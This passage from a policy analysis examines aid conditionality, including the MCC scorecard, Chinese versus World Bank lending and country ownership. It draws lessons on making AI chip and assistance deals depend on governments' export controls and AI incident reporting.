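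Incident reporting would be hard to reward under such a contract. If the supplier paid for a low number of incidents, ministries would have a reason to hide them, and if it paid for each report, ministries would file trivial ones. The supplier could instead have an inspector independently find a sample of incidents and check how many the government had reported. This would measure the government's own work and produce a result within a year.

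### Laws, habits and inspections

The lending record suggests that a supplier can most easily obtain a one-off legal act, such as a new law. It can make the law a prior action, delivering nothing until the government passes it, so it doesn't need to threaten the government afterwards. But a law may change very little. Zambia's government under Kenneth Kaunda formally abolished price controls as part of an IMF programme but, according to Gunning, kept enforcing them. A government could likewise pass a law on AI incident reports and never staff the office that receives them.

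Donors find it much harder to buy a practice that has to continue. Kenya was not unusual in reversing its trade reforms. Gunning cites research on ten African countries, seven of which reversed their trade liberalisation, some more than once. Yearly model tests would probably also stop once the supplier's assistance ended, unless some group inside the country wanted them.

If outsiders can inspect a commitment, such as keeping a given number of chips at a named site, there is at least no argument over whether the government complied. The IMF checks numerical targets this way in its reviews and stops the money if a country misses one, unless its Board decides otherwise. World Bank staff supervised failing programmes the most, but the Bank still paid out the loans in full. Inspecting a data centre is therefore of limited use unless a failed inspection automatically holds up the next shipment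 of chips.

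## Choosing recipients by their record: the Millennium Challenge Corporation

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) grades poorer countries every year on published indicators, and a country with bad grades normally cannot get one of its large grants. A lender that pays for promises has already handed over much of the money when it has to decide whether to punish a government for breaking them. The MCC tries to avoid that decision by judging a government on its record before giving it anything, so there is nothing to take away if the government refuses to reform.

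### From an income test to a grant

Countries must first pass an income test. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the limit was a gross national income of $8,105 per person, according to the MCC's *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The agency listed 91 candidates. Another 13 countries were under the limit, but US law barred them from economic aid, for reasons such as the military coups in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger.

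The MCC then makes a scorecard for each country, including those that the law bars. The MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out 22 indicators in three categories: "ruling justly", "encouraging economic freedom" and "investing in people". Outside organisations supply the data, which range from inflation to the share of girls who finish primary school. Richer countries tend to score better, so the MCC sorts countries into three income groups. On 19 of the indicators, a country passes if it does better than the median of its group. The other three have fixed thresholds, which are inflation of no more than 15 percent, a government accountability score above 17 out of 40, and a personal freedom score above 25 out of 60.

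To pass the whole scorecard, a country must

1. pass at least 11 indicators,
2. pass personal freedom, and
3. pass either control of corruption or government accountability.

The MCC calls the requirements on freedom and on corruption or accountability "hard hurdles", because good results on other indicators cannot make up for failing one. Burkina Faso passed 13 indicators in fiscal year 2026 but still failed because it scored 24.1 for personal freedom, according to the MCC's *2026 Country Scorebook*.

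Passing the scorecard only gets a country considered. The MCC's board chooses the recipients, and senior government officials, including the Secretary of State, hold five of its nine seats. By law, the board also weighs the opportunity for economic growth and the money available. It can allow for gaps and delays in the data and consider matters the scorecard leaves out, such as foreign policy and opportunities for American companies.

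The board invites the countries it selects to develop a compact, a five-year grant agreement that the MCC and the government design together to address the main obstacles to growth. A country that falls short of the standard but is improving may get a smaller "threshold programme" instead. To receive a second compact, a government must have carried out the first one well and improved its scorecard results in the meantime.

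The MCC can suspend or terminate a programme if the partner government significantly reverses its policies. Deciding whether to do so is as awkward for the MCC as it is for the IMF or the World Bank, although a government that hopes for a second compact has a reason to avoid such a reversal during the first.

### Liberia's scorecard

Liberia, with an income of $760 per person, belongs to the poorest group. It passed 12 of the 22 indicators for fiscal year 2026.

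| Category | Passed | Not passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling justly | Personal freedom, control of corruption, government accountability, freedom of information | Government effectiveness, rule of law |
| Encouraging economic freedom | International market access, market competitiveness, inflation, property and land rights, women in the economy, regulatory quality | Access to credit, employment opportunity, trade policy, business start-up |
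| Investing in people | Chronic disease, health expenditures | Child health, natural resource protection, girls' primary education, workforce development (no data) |

Liberia cleared both hurdles but only narrowly passed overall. Its corruption score was only 0.09 above the median, and its score for regulatory quality equalled the median to two decimal places. If both scores had been slightly lower, Liberia would have had ten passes and failed.

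The government works hard to avoid this. Its finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which in October 2026 held a four-day retreat on keeping the country eligible, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). The board selected Liberia in December 2024 to develop its second compact. MCC officials now hope to sign it in December 2027, allAfrica's *Liberia* reports. The reward would then begin three years after the selection, and most of the compact's five years would fall after President Joseph Boakai's current term ends in January 2030.

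### Do governments reform in order to qualify?

The MCC claims in *Who We Select* that its eligibility criteria do good beyond the grants themselves, and calls this the "MCC Effect". Independent researchers have looked for this effect in the indicators and in officials' opinions.

Johnson and Zajonc (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, compared how many indicators potential recipients improved before and after the MCC was created. Allowing for general trends over time, they found that potential recipients improved on more indicators afterwards. However, the MCC was only two years old, so the study could detect only quick changes. A count of improved indicators can also show that governments responded, but it is little guide to how much they changed, because it gives a slightly shorter procedure for registering a company the same weight as a thorough reform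 of the courts.

Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, in the 2012 version of *Does Conditionality Work?*, concentrated on corruption, which was then a compulsory indicator. They compared changes in corruption scores between countries with stronger and weaker incentives to respond to the MCC, using several definitions of each group. They found a strong effect soon after the US government announced the scheme. The effect then weakened, apparently because governments became less sure when the money would come and how much there would be.

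The effect may have faded for another reason. The corruption scores rest on surveys and expert assessments, and a new anti-corruption office might impress the experts before officials take fewer bribes. If the office then achieved little, the scores would stop improving even if the money were certain. Still, the researchers' explanation fits how one would expect an incentive to work, and it matters for AI suppliers, whose offers have also been uncertain.

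For *Measuring the Policy Influence of the Millennium Challenge Corporation*, Parks and Rice (2013) surveyed policymakers and development practitioners in poorer countries. Many believed the eligibility criteria had influenced reforms. A survey can uncover motives that a statistical comparison misses. But people who spent years on their country's eligibility are likely to think the work mattered, and they cannot know what their government would have done without the criteria.

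The three studies have different weaknesses but point in the same direction, so it is reasonable to believe that the prospect of a compact has led some governments to reform. In Gunning's terms, the evidence suggests that selectivity can bring about reforms that would not have happened otherwise. It is much less clear whether the reforms last. A government might dissolve its eligibility office and let its scores fall once it becomes too rich for MCC aid.

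### Errors, small rewards and excluded countries

Niger passed 14 indicators for fiscal year 2026, including all six under "ruling justly", although US law bars it from aid because of a military coup. It scored 20.4 out of 40 for government accountability, well above the passing threshold. The MCC acknowledges that its data can lag behind events, which may explain these results. The legal bar prevented a mistake here, but it would not apply to a less visible decline, such as a government slowly taking control of its courts.

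Grading against a median also means that about half of each income group must fail each of those 19 indicators, even if every country improves. A government can therefore lose a pass because other countries in its group reformed faster, or because its economy grew and moved it into a richer group with higher standards.

Because a country needs only 11 passes out of 22, one bad measurement rarely decides the result, except on the hurdles, where a single score can. The board can correct obvious errors by looking at other evidence, but the same discretion also lets it favour friends.

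The reward may also be too small. The MCC (2024) announced that 26 of the 76 countries it graded for fiscal year 2025 passed. In December 2025 the board selected one new country for a compact. If 26 passing countries had an equal chance of a single compact worth $300 million, each could expect about $11.5 million, which might not persuade a president to prosecute a powerful ally for corruption. This calculation exaggerates the problem, since some passing countries already have compacts and a government can improve its chances.

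A public grade can also have some effect even if no compact funding follows. *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026), a story from the Monrovia newspaper *The New Dawn* carried by allAfrica, reported the country's poor results in employment, education and health along with its pass. Opposition politicians can use such results against a government. An AI supplier that kept its assessments confidential would lose this benefit.

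Another common argument for selectivity is that aid does more good where policies are better. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?*, an essay by a former British Treasury official, finds modest evidence for this. Aid seems to work slightly better in countries with better policies, but the difference disappears after small changes to the statistical model, and aid still helps growth where policies are poor. Donors could gain much more by moving money to the countries with the most poor people. *Political Conditionalities and Foreign Aid* (Faust, Molenaers and Dellepiane, 2013) also considered the effect of greater selectivity on development unresolved.

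The essay nevertheless supports a form of selectivity in which donors make long-term, predictable commitments to governments whose policies are likely to benefit the poor. Its main criticism is that frequently stopping and restarting aid makes it less useful. Selectivity avoids this only if donors judge countries on lasting performance and do not reconsider their commitments every time a score changes.

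Excluding badly governed countries from AI assistance helps protect the supplier's technology, but it does little for the safety of the public in those countries. A supplier worried that its chips will be diverted and resold can sensibly refuse to send them to a country that does not control its ports. But hospitals and police there can still download an open model and run it without any of the tests that a safety commitment would have required.

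Threshold programmes would partly solve this problem. A supplier could fund an AI regulator or a testing laboratory in a country that did not yet qualify for chips, and such help carries little risk of diversion. The supplier would also have to choose its candidates differently from the MCC, whose pool is based on income. Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore, three of the five countries on the American chip-licence list of November 2026, are not MCC candidates. A pool based on planned data centres or chip imports would fit the risk better.

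### A less certain reward

The MCC survived the American aid cuts of 2025, but its board terminated some of its programmes after a warning that many might end, according to headlines alongside Saldinger (2025), *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria*. A termination that the partner country did nothing to deserve discourages governments considering difficult reforms, because good behaviour then gives them less protection.

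The agency's purpose changed too. The MCC (2024) described its mission as reducing poverty through sustainable economic growth, but a year later the MCC (2025) said it focused on advancing America's economic and strategic interests. Under the selection rules for fiscal year 2026, the board is to consider "America First priorities", including critical supply chains and investment opportunities for American businesses.

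The same rules relaxed the hurdle on corruption. A country previously had to pass the corruption indicator but can now pass the one for government accountability instead. Saldinger reported that the changes would allow more countries to qualify. The changes also reduced the reward for fighting corruption, the area in which Öhler and colleagues had found an effect.

The MCC must by law publish its criteria at least 60 days before its board selects countries. It published the new rules on 3 October 2025, and the board voted on 17 December. That gave governments enough time to comment but far too little to improve a court system, so new criteria can at first reward only what countries have already done.

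The board chose Ecuador for a compact, and Bolivia and Guatemala to develop threshold programmes. The MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) praised Ecuador's scorecard and willingness to reform, and also mentioned the chance to strengthen American partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. An African government can't gain that last advantage through reform. Ecuador also belongs to the richest of the three income groups, a group the MCC added in fiscal year 2025 after Congress raised the income limit. None of the 46 countries in the poorest group won a new compact that December.

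One defence of the system is that these political choices are at least visible, since anyone can compare Ecuador's scorecard with those of the countries the board passed over and question the decision. No such comparison is possible for the American list of countries that need chip licences.

The MCC's funding remains limited. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requested $609 million and proposed to cancel $385 million left over from earlier years. Divided equally among all 91 candidates, the request would come to less than $7 million each.

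A country's legal status can also change faster than the MCC can prepare a grant. Ncube (2026), in *Ghana Seeks a New US Grant Deal After Debt Default*, reports that Ghana lost access in 2025 because of its debt default, then returned to the candidate list and began talks on a third compact. Six countries that the law barred in fiscal year 2026, including Ghana, Syria and Venezuela, were candidates for 2027, while Afghanistan and Chad went from candidates to barred. The chance of returning gives a barred government a useful incentive, but such rapid changes make it harder for any government to count on a reward that takes three years to arrive.

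It will take several years of data to show whether governments now make less effort to qualify. There is reason to expect that they do, because the earlier research on corruption found that the incentive weakened when the reward became uncertain, and the reward has since become more uncertain.

### A scorecard for AI

The MCC's *Selection Indicators* lists the properties the agency looks for in an indicator. An independent third party should produce and publish it. It should cover many countries in a comparable way, measure something governments can influence, be reasonably stable from year to year, and have a clear link to growth and poverty reduction. An AI scorecard would need a link to AI risk instead, and governments should find it hard to raise their scores without reducing that risk.

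One possible criterion is whether a country has an export-control law and enforces it. It is easy to check that the law exists, but that does not show whether officials enforce it, and the number of seizures is little better as evidence. The nearest existing measure is probably the Peddling Peril Index, in which the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, ranks countries' controls on strategic goods, though it was not designed for AI chips.

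Independent auditors could provide a better indicator by choosing imported servers at random and checking whether each was at its recorded location. Even this indicator could mislead if the scorecard used medians. Suppose the auditors looked for 100 servers in each of two countries and found 97 in one and 93 in the other. Chance could easily produce that gap, yet it might put one country above the median and the other below. A fixed standard of, say, 90 percent, with a second inspection for countries close to it, would be fairer.

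Auditors who only counted servers would miss barred companies that rent time on them, so they would also need to examine customer records. Data-centre operators might refuse to show these to an outside body. A supplier could send its own inspectors instead, but the scorecard would then no longer be independent, and a government that failed would suspect a commercial motive.

For a duty to report serious AI incidents, the indicator could be the share of independently discovered incidents that appear in the government's register. The same check would suit a payment-by-results contract. Auditors could look for incidents in court cases, complaints and news stories. In a small country they might find only five, so one missing report would lower the score from 100 to 80 percent. Pooling several years would make the score less sensitive to a single missing report, but a government that had just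 set up a good reporting office would then have to wait for its reward.

The auditors would also find fewer incidents in a country where journalists are afraid to write about them, so a repressive government's register could look complete even if incidents were missing. This is a reason for an AI scorecard to require a minimum standard of press freedom, apart from any general wish to reward democracies. Auditors could also submit test reports and measure how quickly officials investigated them, which wouldn't depend on the number of real incidents. But officials might learn to recognise the tests, and a prompt investigation would reduce harm only if the regulator then made someone fix the system.

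Of the two, the export-control indicator is closer to being usable, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Suppliers also have more reason to pay for it. If an AI scorecard let strong results in one area offset weak ones in another, a government could guard its chips, leave its incident-reporting office unstaffed and still qualify. To prevent this, the supplier would have to make incident reporting a separate requirement and be willing to refuse a sale to a buyer that failed it, even if the buyer's chips were secure.

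## When another lender asks for less: Chinese finance and Western conditions

If a supplier turns a government away for failing to meet its conditions, the government may go to a competitor. Development lending offers the best evidence on how much this matters, because China became a major lender to Africa after 2000 and asked for few of the policy changes that the World Bank wanted. Such a rival can weaken conditions in two ways. The established lender may ask for less to keep its borrowers, or a borrower may accept the same terms and then neglect them because losing the loan would now hurt it less.

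### Three governments with a choice

Angola had such a choice when its civil war ended in 2002. The IMF and the World Bank planned to help pay for reconstruction if the government freed its markets, became more open about its finances and stopped using oil as collateral for short-term loans. China then offered a $2 billion loan secured on oil, repayable over 17 years at 1.5 percentage points above Libor, a benchmark rate for lending between banks. According to *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2015), Angola took the Chinese loan and refused the IMF and World Bank programme. By 2010 China had committed about $14.5 billion in aid to Angola.

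Countries other than China can also draw a government away from a conditional loan, even when they offer less money. After President Mubarak's fall in 2011, Egypt turned down a $3 billion loan already agreed with the IMF and the World Bank, which wanted more open public accounts and better-targeted subsidies. It then accepted an unconditional $1 billion grant from Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion deal, worth at least 90 percent of its GDP, in which Chinese companies would build infrastructure in return for mining rights. Signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief by the IMF, the World Bank and Western donors, so the government reduced the deal to $3 billion and stopped offering the mining assets as collateral. Western lenders kept their influence because China could not forgive the debts that the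 country owed them.

### Whether the World Bank asks for less

Hernandez looked for a general pattern in how the World Bank reacted to Chinese lending in 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013. The Bank could have dropped conditions to compete with China, or added them because cheap Chinese loans threatened a country's ability to repay its debts.

For each country and year, he calculated the average number of conditions per World Bank project and tested whether it was lower the year after China committed more aid. The Chinese figures start in 2000 and come from AidData, an American research lab that identifies Chinese projects largely from media reports, since China publishes no figures for each recipient. The statistical model accounted for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year. The second adjustment was essential because the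 Bank was cutting its conditions across Africa while Chinese lending grew. The average number of conditions per project was 20 or more in almost every year from the late 1980s to 2007, and 7.6 in 2013.

The published version, Hernandez (2017), reports that countries assisted by China receive 15 percent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. That can't be right as stated, because a ten-point increase would then remove about 80 percent of the conditions. The effect in the working paper's tables appears much smaller, at −0.153 for each "log point" of Chinese aid, or each multiplication of the aid by about 2.7. The tables describe their figures as marginal effects, which in this kind of model are changes in the number of conditions. On that reading, nearly tripling Chinese aid removes about 0.15 of one condition from a loan that typically had between ten and twenty.

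Hernandez instead converted the figure as if it were a percentage. The same conversion led him to report an implausible result, that one percent more French aid would bring 219 percent more World Bank conditions. The direction of his finding therefore deserves more weight than its size.

Even the direction of the effect is not entirely certain. The main test for China used only 126 observations, each covering one country in one year. The effect lost statistical significance without most of the control variables, but regained it in models that accounted for other new donors. In those last models, Kuwaiti aid was associated with *more* World Bank conditions, which competition alone does not explain, because Arab donors also ask for few reforms.

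Hernandez had expected middle-income countries to benefit most, because they usually have more bargaining power, but China's effect appeared in low-income ones. He suggests that China's interest in poor countries gave them options they would otherwise have lacked. Aid from established donors never reduced the Bank's conditions, and after 2000 French and British aid was associated with more conditions. This fits the competition explanation better, since France and Britain are influential members of the Bank and have little reason to undercut it.

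Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, tried to replicate the analysis exactly but could not. She extended it to 132 countries, using newer AidData figures that identified cancelled and suspended projects. She also separated prior actions, which are binding, from benchmarks, which only track progress. A government has much more reason to bargain over a prior action like the one Peru accepted in 2002, to privatise its electricity generation company, than over a benchmark like the one Lesotho accepted in 2001, to release a monthly budget report.

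Maroof also split the Chinese money into concessional aid, which made up 47 percent of the total, and finance closer to market terms, which made up 53 percent. The table gives her estimates of how the number of prior actions per project changes with each log point of Chinese finance.

| Chinese finance | Africa | All 132 countries |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −0.061 (significant) | 0.023 (not significant) |
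| Concessional | −0.078 (significant) | −0.015 (not significant) |
| Closer to market terms | 0.020 (not significant) | 0.013 (not significant) |

The African effect is again small. A rough calculation from the first row suggests that a country that went from no Chinese finance to $50 million a year would get about one fewer prior action, compared with a worldwide average of about 13 per project. Losing one could matter a lot if it was the privatisation, but we can't tell from a count which condition was dropped. Benchmarks in Africa did not clearly change, as we would expect if borrowers bargain only over terms that can cost them money.

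Maroof concludes that the effect is limited to Africa, where Chinese competition was strongest. But when she puts all the regions into one model and lets the effect differ between them, the estimate for Africa is close to zero, and no other region clearly differs from it. The African result therefore depends on analysing Africa separately. Clark and Dolan, whose work McLean cites, found that Chinese bilateral aid had no effect on how stringent the Bank's conditions were.

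The studies may disagree partly because they count conditions that governments don't mind along with conditions they fear. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* argues that an authoritarian government can accept an energy-efficiency reform, even an expensive one, but has good reason to resist independent courts and open public accounts, which could weaken its hold on power. A sensible government would therefore bargain hardest against the second kind. McLean found that borrowers that shared China's foreign policy preferences and received more Chinese aid accepted fewer conditions in these sensitive areas, as well as fewer overall.

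If she is right, a rival supplier would weaken AI safety commitments more than it would weaken security conditions. A public register of AI incidents is more embarrassing to a government than a locked server room, because it exposes the failures of ministries and police forces. A government with close ties to China would probably give up the register first.

### Whether borrowers comply less

A rival lender can also change how a borrower behaves without changing the contract, which is harder to observe. Watkins (2022), in *Undermining conditionality?*, studied this effect using project-level data on whether governments complied with World Bank agreements in 42 sub-Saharan countries from 2000 to 2014. He found that governments with more Chinese finance, counting both concessional and commercial, were less likely to comply.

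He gives two reasons to expect this. A government with Chinese money depends less on Western donors, so a suspended loan does less damage. The donors' threats also become less believable, presumably because a donor that cuts off a country with other options may lose its influence there. In the bargaining model set out earlier, a stronger outside option would thus reduce both the loss from a cut-off and the chance of one.

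Chinese finance was large enough to have this effect. Watkins puts American commitments to sub-Saharan Africa in the same years at $106 billion and describes Chinese finance as similar in size. But the region also had the World Bank's worst compliance record, with governments complying in an average of 60 percent of projects in 2014. Weak administrations or civil wars, rather than Chinese finance, could explain much of that.

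If the Bank was also asking for less, the fall in compliance is more striking, since lighter terms should be easier to meet. But the two findings cover slightly different sets of loans. The counts of conditions come from loans that support policy reform, while Watkins also included ordinary projects, where compliance may mean providing staff or paying the government's share on time.

### Which came first

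Reverse causation could explain all these results. A government that doesn't intend to reform has good reason to seek Chinese loans, so poor compliance may attract Chinese money. A country that has fallen out with the World Bank may also borrow little from it, with few conditions, and turn to China for the rest.

Hernandez and Maroof deal with this mainly by comparing each year's conditions with the previous year's Chinese aid. A loan negotiated this year cannot have caused a Chinese commitment made last year, but a finance minister who expects a difficult negotiation in Washington can seek Chinese aid in advance. Controlling for lasting differences between countries accounts for governments that are always hostile to reform, but not for those that become hostile during the period.

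Watkins also used an instrumental variable, a statistical tool for isolating changes in Chinese finance that the recipient did not cause. His version combines changes over time with each country's usual probability of receiving Chinese finance. When China lends more for its own reasons, frequent borrowers should receive more than infrequent ones, whatever their governments think of the World Bank that year. If compliance then falls mainly among the frequent borrowers, Chinese money is a more likely cause than a change in attitude. His result held under this method.

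The method's weakness is its assumption that those changes affect compliance only through Chinese finance. Years of heavy Chinese lending might also have been years of strong Chinese demand for oil and copper. An oil exporter would then have depended less on the World Bank even if it had never borrowed from China.

The end of the Cold War is a different kind of test, because African borrowers did not cause the Soviet collapse. Research that McLean reviews found that once governments could no longer turn to the Soviet Union, donors enforced conditions better and aid did more to promote democracy. Donors also no longer needed anti-communist allies, so the loss of the rival is only part of the explanation. Still, this is the same pattern in reverse, and together with Watkins's result it makes weaker compliance the better supported of the two effects.

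### What "unconditional" leaves out

China's government says it does not use aid to interfere in other countries' affairs or to seek political privileges. This seems broadly accurate in the narrow sense that China does not require domestic policy reforms, but its finance comes with other kinds of terms.

Maroof describes Chinese aid as often "tied", meaning that Chinese firms must carry out the project. The money may then pass from a Chinese state bank to a Chinese company without reaching the recipient's treasury. Chinese lenders may also secure repayment differently. The World Bank and the IMF set conditions partly for this purpose, for example by limiting a borrower's budget deficit. A lender that holds a claim on the country's oil can worry less about the deficit, so China's indifference to fiscal policy is partly a result of having better security for its loans.

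Pressure can also come from outside the contract. Carnegie Endowment's *Conditionality in China's Aid Model* (2012), a summary of a discussion, gives an example of what it calls "cross-conditionality": China cut off energy funding to Indonesia in 2009 because the government was reluctant to buy Chinese aircraft. It also describes "emergent conditionality", in which a country gradually comes to depend on China in strategic parts of its economy. Mattlin and Nojonen, who study Chinese lending, likewise describe influence that follows from dependence. A government that signs such a loan has promised nothing, but it may later depend on the lender too much to risk offending it.

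Until 2021 outsiders had to infer most of this because the contracts were rarely public. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined about a hundred of them. It found confidentiality clauses that stop borrowers from revealing the terms, cancellation clauses that let the lender stop paying out the loan, and acceleration clauses that let it demand the whole debt at once. The paper argued that these rights could let Chinese lenders influence a debtor's domestic and foreign policy. The contracts don't show whether lenders have used these rights, and a government that has spent the money may be unable to repay early. But the clauses give the lender leverage after it has paid out the loan, which the World Bank's conditions mostly failed to do.

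The confidentiality clauses also prevent parliament, journalists and other creditors from objecting to the terms, since none of them can see the contract. If an AI contract contained a similar clause, doctors might not learn that the supplier had the right to switch off their hospital's model over an unrelated dispute until it did so.

A borrower comparing a Chinese loan with a World Bank loan is therefore choosing between different kinds of obligation. A president may well prefer the Chinese terms, because their burden falls on a later government or on oil revenue, while the reforms the World Bank asks for offend his supporters now.

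### How strong the option is now

Hernandez, Maroof and Watkins used data that end in 2013 or 2014, when China was still lending heavily. By Maroof's figures, China's worldwide spending peaked at around $70 billion in 2009 and still exceeded that of the United States or the World Bank from 2011 to 2013. Chinese lenders have since become more cautious in Africa, where new loans are well below their mid-2010s level. Loans from the boom years are also falling due, and many governments now repay Chinese lenders more than they receive in new loans.

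For such a government, the threat to borrow from China instead has lost much of its force. The government may even need the IMF or the World Bank more, to keep up its payments to Chinese banks. China can still offer a struggling debtor more time to repay. This requires no new money, and a government close to default might value it more than a new road.

Western governments have cut aid since 2025, so they too are offering less, and their threat to withdraw it is weaker. If the assistance in the earlier numerical example were worth 50 instead of 100, the threat would only just deter a breach, even if detection always led to a cut-off. Weaker competition from China therefore does not automatically make Western conditions effective again.

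The option of borrowing from China is most useful to governments that can pledge oil or minerals, as Angola did, and to those with a record of Chinese projects and foreign policies similar to China's. McLean argues that the World Bank has reason to doubt any other government's threat to turn to China. The option is least useful to a country that needs debt relief from many creditors, as Congo did.

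Western leverage over AI assistance also depends on what is scarce. A Chinese bank could finance a data centre's construction and power supply, but its loan would not provide advanced chips. A government that wants American chips therefore has a weaker alternative than Angola had in 2003, when Chinese money could buy nearly everything the country needed to rebuild. Where a free Chinese model would meet a government's needs, a Western lender has little more leverage than the World Bank had in Angola.

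## Country ownership and conditions set from outside

Country ownership is the principle that a recipient government sets its own priorities and leads its own reforms. A supplier with enough leverage to dictate terms, such as a seller of scarce chips, must still decide whether to write the conditions itself or build on what the recipient already wants. Aid donors promised to build on recipients' priorities in three international declarations between 2005 and 2011. They only partly kept that promise, but the arguments for it also apply to AI.

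### Three declarations

In March 2005, ministers from rich and poor countries and the heads of aid agencies endorsed the Paris Declaration. It commits recipients to write national development strategies after broad consultation, and donors to respect recipients' leadership (OECD, *The Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness and the Accra Agenda for Action*, 2008). The United States and China both took part.

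Donors also promised to draw their conditions from the recipient's own strategy "whenever possible". They could add others only if they had a sound justification, and had to do so openly and in close consultation with other donors and interested groups. Under such a rule, an AI supplier could require incident reports if the country's AI strategy already planned them. Otherwise, it would have to explain why it wanted them.

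At Accra in September 2008, donors agreed to work with recipients on a "limited set of mutually agreed conditions". They also promised to publish every condition linked to a payment and to share their spending plans with recipients three to five years ahead. Recipients promised to involve their parliaments and citizens, since country ownership of a strategy has to extend beyond the president's office.

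The third agreement was the *Busan Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation* (2011), which came out of the Fourth High Level Forum on Aid Effectiveness. It repeated the principle of ownership but made two exceptions that would matter for AI. Developing countries that help other developing countries, as China does, follow the principles only voluntarily. Donors may also withhold commercially sensitive terms, which could include much of a contract for an American full-stack package.

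### What the surveys found

Governments checked their progress in surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2011. The 2011 survey covered 78 countries that had volunteered to take part and together received about three-quarters of the core aid to developing countries. The OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011) reports that donors and recipients met only one of 13 targets, the one on coordinating technical help, which they had already passed by 2007.

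| Undertaking | Mainly up to | Result in 2010 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a sound national development strategy | Recipients | 37% | 75% |
| Countries whose public financial management had improved since 2005 | Recipients | 38% | 50% |
| Aid to governments that went through their own financial systems* | Donors | 48% | 55% |
| Aid to governments that arrived, and appeared in their accounts, in the planned year* | Both | 43% | 71% |
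| Countries where both sides reviewed each other's performance | Both | 38% | 100% |
| Technical help given through coordinated programmes | Donors | 57% | 50% |

*These rows cover only the 32 countries that took part in both the first and the last survey.

Recipients appear to have done more than donors. The share of recipients with sound strategies more than tripled in five years, although it started low. Donors did not systematically channel more aid through a country's financial systems when those systems became more reliable.

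No indicator measured whether donors drew their conditions from national strategies, though many donors said they generally did. The OECD cites an evaluation for the World Bank which suggested that donors shared a single list of conditions in about three-quarters of the countries where they supported the government's budget. But there were signs that the lists had grown to include reforms that individual donors favoured, so a shared list was not necessarily the recipient's own.

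An earlier OECD progress report found that ownership of national strategies had increased but often remained narrowly based. In the 2011 survey, 14 countries answered extra questions on the subject. Parliament had helped to write the strategy in about half of them, and in almost a third it had not discussed the strategy at all. If a supplier bases its conditions on a national AI strategy, those conditions may therefore reflect the views of only one ministry.

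### Reforms without support at home

The practical argument for ownership is that a government will not keep up a reform it does not want. The lending record of the IMF and the World Bank supports this. Killick's research, summarised in *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?*, found that conditions were associated with reform only where the government already intended to improve its policies. *Country Ownership of Reform Programs* argues that programmes succeed more often where governments own them, and that ownership is associated with "domestic legitimation", meaning acceptance of the programme at home.

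These are correlations, and ownership is hard to measure before the result is known. An evaluator who sees a reform survive may conclude that the government wanted it, which makes the argument true by definition. Competent governments may also be better at both winning support for reforms and carrying them out.

With budget support, the donor pays into the recipient's general budget, and the government spends the money through its own ministries and accounts. Dijkstra (2018) reviewed the evidence on this kind of aid for a Swedish government expert group. According to Development Today's *What killed budget support* (2018), she found that it was effective and cheaper than project aid, and that donors abandoned it because they did not trust recipient governments.

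Her finding suggests that donors can let governments manage money without wasting it. It is weaker evidence that ownership caused the good results, because donors presumably chose governments they trusted. Dijkstra (2015), in *The New Aid Paradigm*, had already called the approach of those years, which combined selectivity with ownership, a case of "policy incoherence". A government that must have policies donors consider good in order to qualify is not entirely free to write its own strategy.

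Dornan (2017), in *How new is the 'new' conditionality?*, looked at the question from the recipients' side in small island states. Devpolicy's *How new is 'new conditionality'?* (2017) explains that donors had unusual influence in all three countries he studied because they paid for day-to-day government spending as well as investment. Donors tried to increase ownership while also using budget support to promote reform. Guillaumont and colleagues report that officials there described budget support as a way to "incentivise" and "reward" reform.

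Some recipient governments wanted donors to take the blame for reforms that the governments themselves favoured, so country ownership is compatible with conditions as long as somebody in the government wants the reform. But when donors pay the civil service's running costs, an outsider can hardly tell whether the government agrees with a reform or accepts it because it depends on the money.

The argument supports tying AI assistance to duties that some group in the recipient country wants carried out. A central bank that loses money to AI-assisted fraud, for example, will probably keep reporting cases after the supplier's grant ends.

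Money can help build the missing capacity, but slowly. The OECD cites an evaluation of technical help with public finances in which an extra $40–50 million a year was associated with a rise of only half a point in a country's average quality score. The evaluation also linked longer donor engagement to better results, mainly in planning, formal rules and work done by a few central offices. Similarly, an AI supplier might help a regulator write good testing rules but have little effect on what happens in district hospitals.

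### To whom a government answers

The argument from legitimacy is that a government should answer to its citizens for its policies, and a condition set from outside makes it answer to the supplier instead. This would hold even if every recipient kept its word. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* gives the example of a rich donor from Mars who offers British ministries money for whatever projects they want. Ministers would negotiate with the Martians instead of the Treasury, and the cabinet could no longer set priorities for the whole government.

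Something similar happened in Tanzania, which once estimated that it had to report on 20,000 performance criteria a year to more than 50 donors. The essay also points out that a minister who can truthfully say a foreign agency made a decision is harder to hold responsible for it. Being able to blame donors helped Dornan's reformers, but it also helps governments that want to avoid scrutiny.

A supplier's contract might specify how a ministry must test a diagnostic model. If the model then misses cancers in patients from one region, the minister and the supplier can blame each other, since the supplier chose the tests and the ministry accepted them. Parliament may not have seen the contract. If the ministry had set the tests under a national law, patients would at least know whose decision to challenge.

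This argument assumes that the government answers to its citizens. Where it does not, an appeal to sovereignty may protect the ruler more than the public. A condition that requires such a government to report AI incidents publicly could make it more accountable, because journalists and patients would have information it preferred to hide. This condition is easier to defend as legitimate than one that determines which AI systems the country may use.

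### What developing countries have asked for

Governments of developing countries have generally not rejected rules on AI risk. The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, makes minimising risks one of five areas for action. The others are gaining the benefits of AI, building capabilities, cooperation and investment. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, alongside the United States and China.

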